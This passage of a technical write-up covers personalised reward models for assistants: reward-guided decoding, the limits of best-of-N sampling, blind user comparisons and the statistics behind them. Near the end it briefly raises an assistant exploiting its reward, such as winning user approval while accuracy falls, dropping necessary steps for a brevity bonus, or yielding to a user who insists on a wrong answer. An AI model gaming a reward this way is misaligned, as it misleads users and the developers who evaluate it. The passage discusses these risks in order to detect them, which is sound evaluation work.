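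These users were unusually easy to learn from, because their preferences changed all at once and they reliably pointed out errors. Real people may put up with a slightly wrong answer and say nothing.

The user correction can go out of date in the same way, so the developer could give old labels less weight. If the invented user had given the 400 labels evenly over a year, and the developer halved a label's weight every three months, the estimates would be about as precise as with 255 equally weighted labels. That loss of precision is reasonable only if the user's tastes change. The developer could test this by predicting the most recent labels with and without the weighting.

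### Why a better reward model may not give a better assistant

In the earlier comparison by Lee and colleagues, the reward model that predicted human choices better led to the worse assistant.

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, studied this mismatch for *reward-guided decoding*, which applies the reward while the assistant is writing. For each possible next token, the software calculates

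score = ln(probability of the token) + λ × reward for the token

and picks the highest. The setting λ controls how much the reward counts.

Their measure, *policy accuracy*, is the share of pairs in which this combined score ranks the user's preferred answer higher. Ordinary accuracy uses the reward model alone. On summaries of Reddit posts, the correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two across methods was only 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the assistant. This means that, of two methods picked at random, the one with the more accurate reward model also has the higher policy accuracy about 54% of the time at 0.08 and about 66% at 0.31. On PRISM, the correlation was 0.17 to 0.29, and none of the personalised reward models predicted choices as well as the best shared one.

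Policy accuracy still concerns answers that somebody else has written, so Rezk and colleagues also had assistants write titles for researchers' papers and measured how many words these shared with the researchers' own titles. With a 7-billion-parameter assistant, the word-overlap score was 45.96 using a shared reward model that was 85.0% accurate, 45.97 using a personalised one that was 65.6% accurate, and 45.46 using no reward.

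Showing the assistant eight relevant examples of the researcher's past choices did better, at 48.90. With a 3-billion-parameter assistant, examples also beat every reward-based method, though not with smaller assistants. This is another reason to give the assistant information directly before building anything more complicated.

A reward model could probably score well on the title test by matching titles to abstracts, without learning anything about the researcher's style, because the rejected titles came from other papers on similar topics. Reward-guided decoding also needs rewards for unfinished answers, which many reward models aren't designed to give. Training on complete answers avoids this problem, so the result doesn't prove that a personal reward is useless for that kind of training.

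Ma and colleagues found a similarly weak link with other ways of using the reward. They ranked reward models by accuracy on their benchmark of personal criteria and by the quality of the resulting answers. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. For two older personalised benchmarks, it was at most 0.14. The reported values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, so they are very uncertain.

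Checking the result with the same reward model that produced it can hide the problem completely. One of Rezk and colleagues' shared reward models scored the titles it had guided higher than the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although the word-overlap score had risen by only half a point.

### When more candidates stop helping

Best-of-N looks like the safest way to use a reward, because every candidate comes from the unmodified assistant. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, worked out how much it can gain. If the quality of the assistant's answers has an average of μ and a typical spread of σ, the expected quality of the chosen answer is roughly

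μ + ρ × σ × c × √(ln N)

where c is a constant and ρ is the correlation between the reward and what the user actually wants. With a perfect reward, ρ is 1. Even then the returns shrink quickly, and doubling the gain from four candidates would take 256. If ρ is zero, extra candidates are wasted. If it is negative, they make the answer worse.

Zhang and He tested this on five writing tasks, using 20 or 30 people with long writing histories for each. They measured quality by word overlap with what the person had written. On scholarly titles, a shared reward model's scores correlated negatively with quality for 46% of requests, compared with 37% for personal reward models. On product reviews, the personal models gave nearly constant scores for a quarter of the users, so they were little help in choosing between responses.

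The proposed remedy is a reward model that predicts both a score and its own uncertainty. It can assign high uncertainty to confusing training examples, which reduces their influence on what it learns. Across the five tasks, the share of requests with a negative correlation fell from 25% to 6%, and no user's model gave near-constant scores any more. With 30 candidates, this method achieved 51% to 84% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought. With only five to ten candidates, it beat training an adapter for each person on three of the five tasks. An ordinary language model given information about the person did no better than chance at matching individual style.

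Adding more candidates can also help at first and then do harm. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains this for questions with a right answer. This can happen when right answers get higher rewards on average, but wrong answers' rewards vary more. With a few candidates, the top-scoring answer is usually right, but as more are added, it is increasingly likely to be a wrong answer that the reward model badly overrates.

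If both sets of rewards follow a bell curve, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

N = exp((μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2 × (σ_wrong − σ_right)²))

If right answers score 1 point higher on average, with a spread of 1, and wrong answers have a spread of 1.5, this happens at about seven candidates. If the wrong answers' spread is 1.25, it happens at nearly 3,000. The number is so sensitive to the spread that a developer can't safely guess it. Yano and colleagues propose estimating it from the rewards of the candidates already written, by fitting two bell curves and assuming that the one with the higher average represents right answers. That assumption fails when the reward model gives wrong answers higher rewards on average.

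A user correction could bring the turning point closer. If the invented user likes short answers, a few wrong answers may get a large bonus for leaving out necessary steps. The developer can limit the correction, start with about four candidate answers and check their facts before choosing one.

### A blind comparison by the same user

The most important test here is to have the person who gave the labels compare the results on their own new requests, and none of these systems has been tested that way.

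The developer trains two versions of the assistant from the same starting model, on the same requests and for the same number of steps. One learns from the panel's score alone and the other from the combined reward. For each new request, the software shows the user an answer from each version in random order and asks which is better, with ties allowed. The developer fixes the number of comparisons in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes a lucky result more likely.

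Suppose the invented user makes 250 comparisons and calls 50 of them ties. In the other 200, the user prefers the version trained on the combined reward 116 times, or 58%. If the two versions were equally good, we would expect 100 wins with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.1. The 116 wins are 2.26 standard deviations above that, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 51% to 65%, so the advantage is probably real but could be tiny.

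At the user's earlier slip rate of 11.3%, a recorded win rate of 58% corresponds to a true preference on about 60% of pairs. If the true win rate is 58%, a test with 200 comparisons will reach significance only about 62% of the time. The developer would need about 300 untied comparisons to raise that chance to 80%.

The test would be more useful with a third version that has the panel-only training and a short written instruction, such as "keep messages brief". If the user likes it as much as the version trained on the combined reward, the extra training wasn't worth the trouble. The user may recognise a version by its short answers despite the shuffling, but they shouldn't know which version the developer hopes will win.

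All versions should also take the same accuracy tests, including those where a user insists on a wrong answer. Suppose the panel-only version gets 270 of 300 questions right and the version trained on the combined reward gets 261, having lost 18 correct answers and gained 9. The drop of 3 points isn't statistically significant (p = 0.12), but the 95% interval includes a loss of more than 6 points, so the result doesn't prove that accuracy held up. It is better to decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, say 2 points, and to test enough questions to rule out a larger one.

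If the user's approval rises but accuracy falls by more than the limit, the training has failed. The developer should go back to the panel-only version and find out what the assistant learned to exploit.

The training has also failed if the gain disappears within a month. A user can like a new style at first but find it irritating with repetition, or the labels may have reflected a project that has since ended. The user should repeat the blind comparison after a month, with new requests and the same two versions. If the combined version now wins 102 of 200 untied comparisons (51%), the fall from 58% could be luck (p = 0.16), so another round would be worthwhile, but the developer should switch back to the panel-only version in the meantime.
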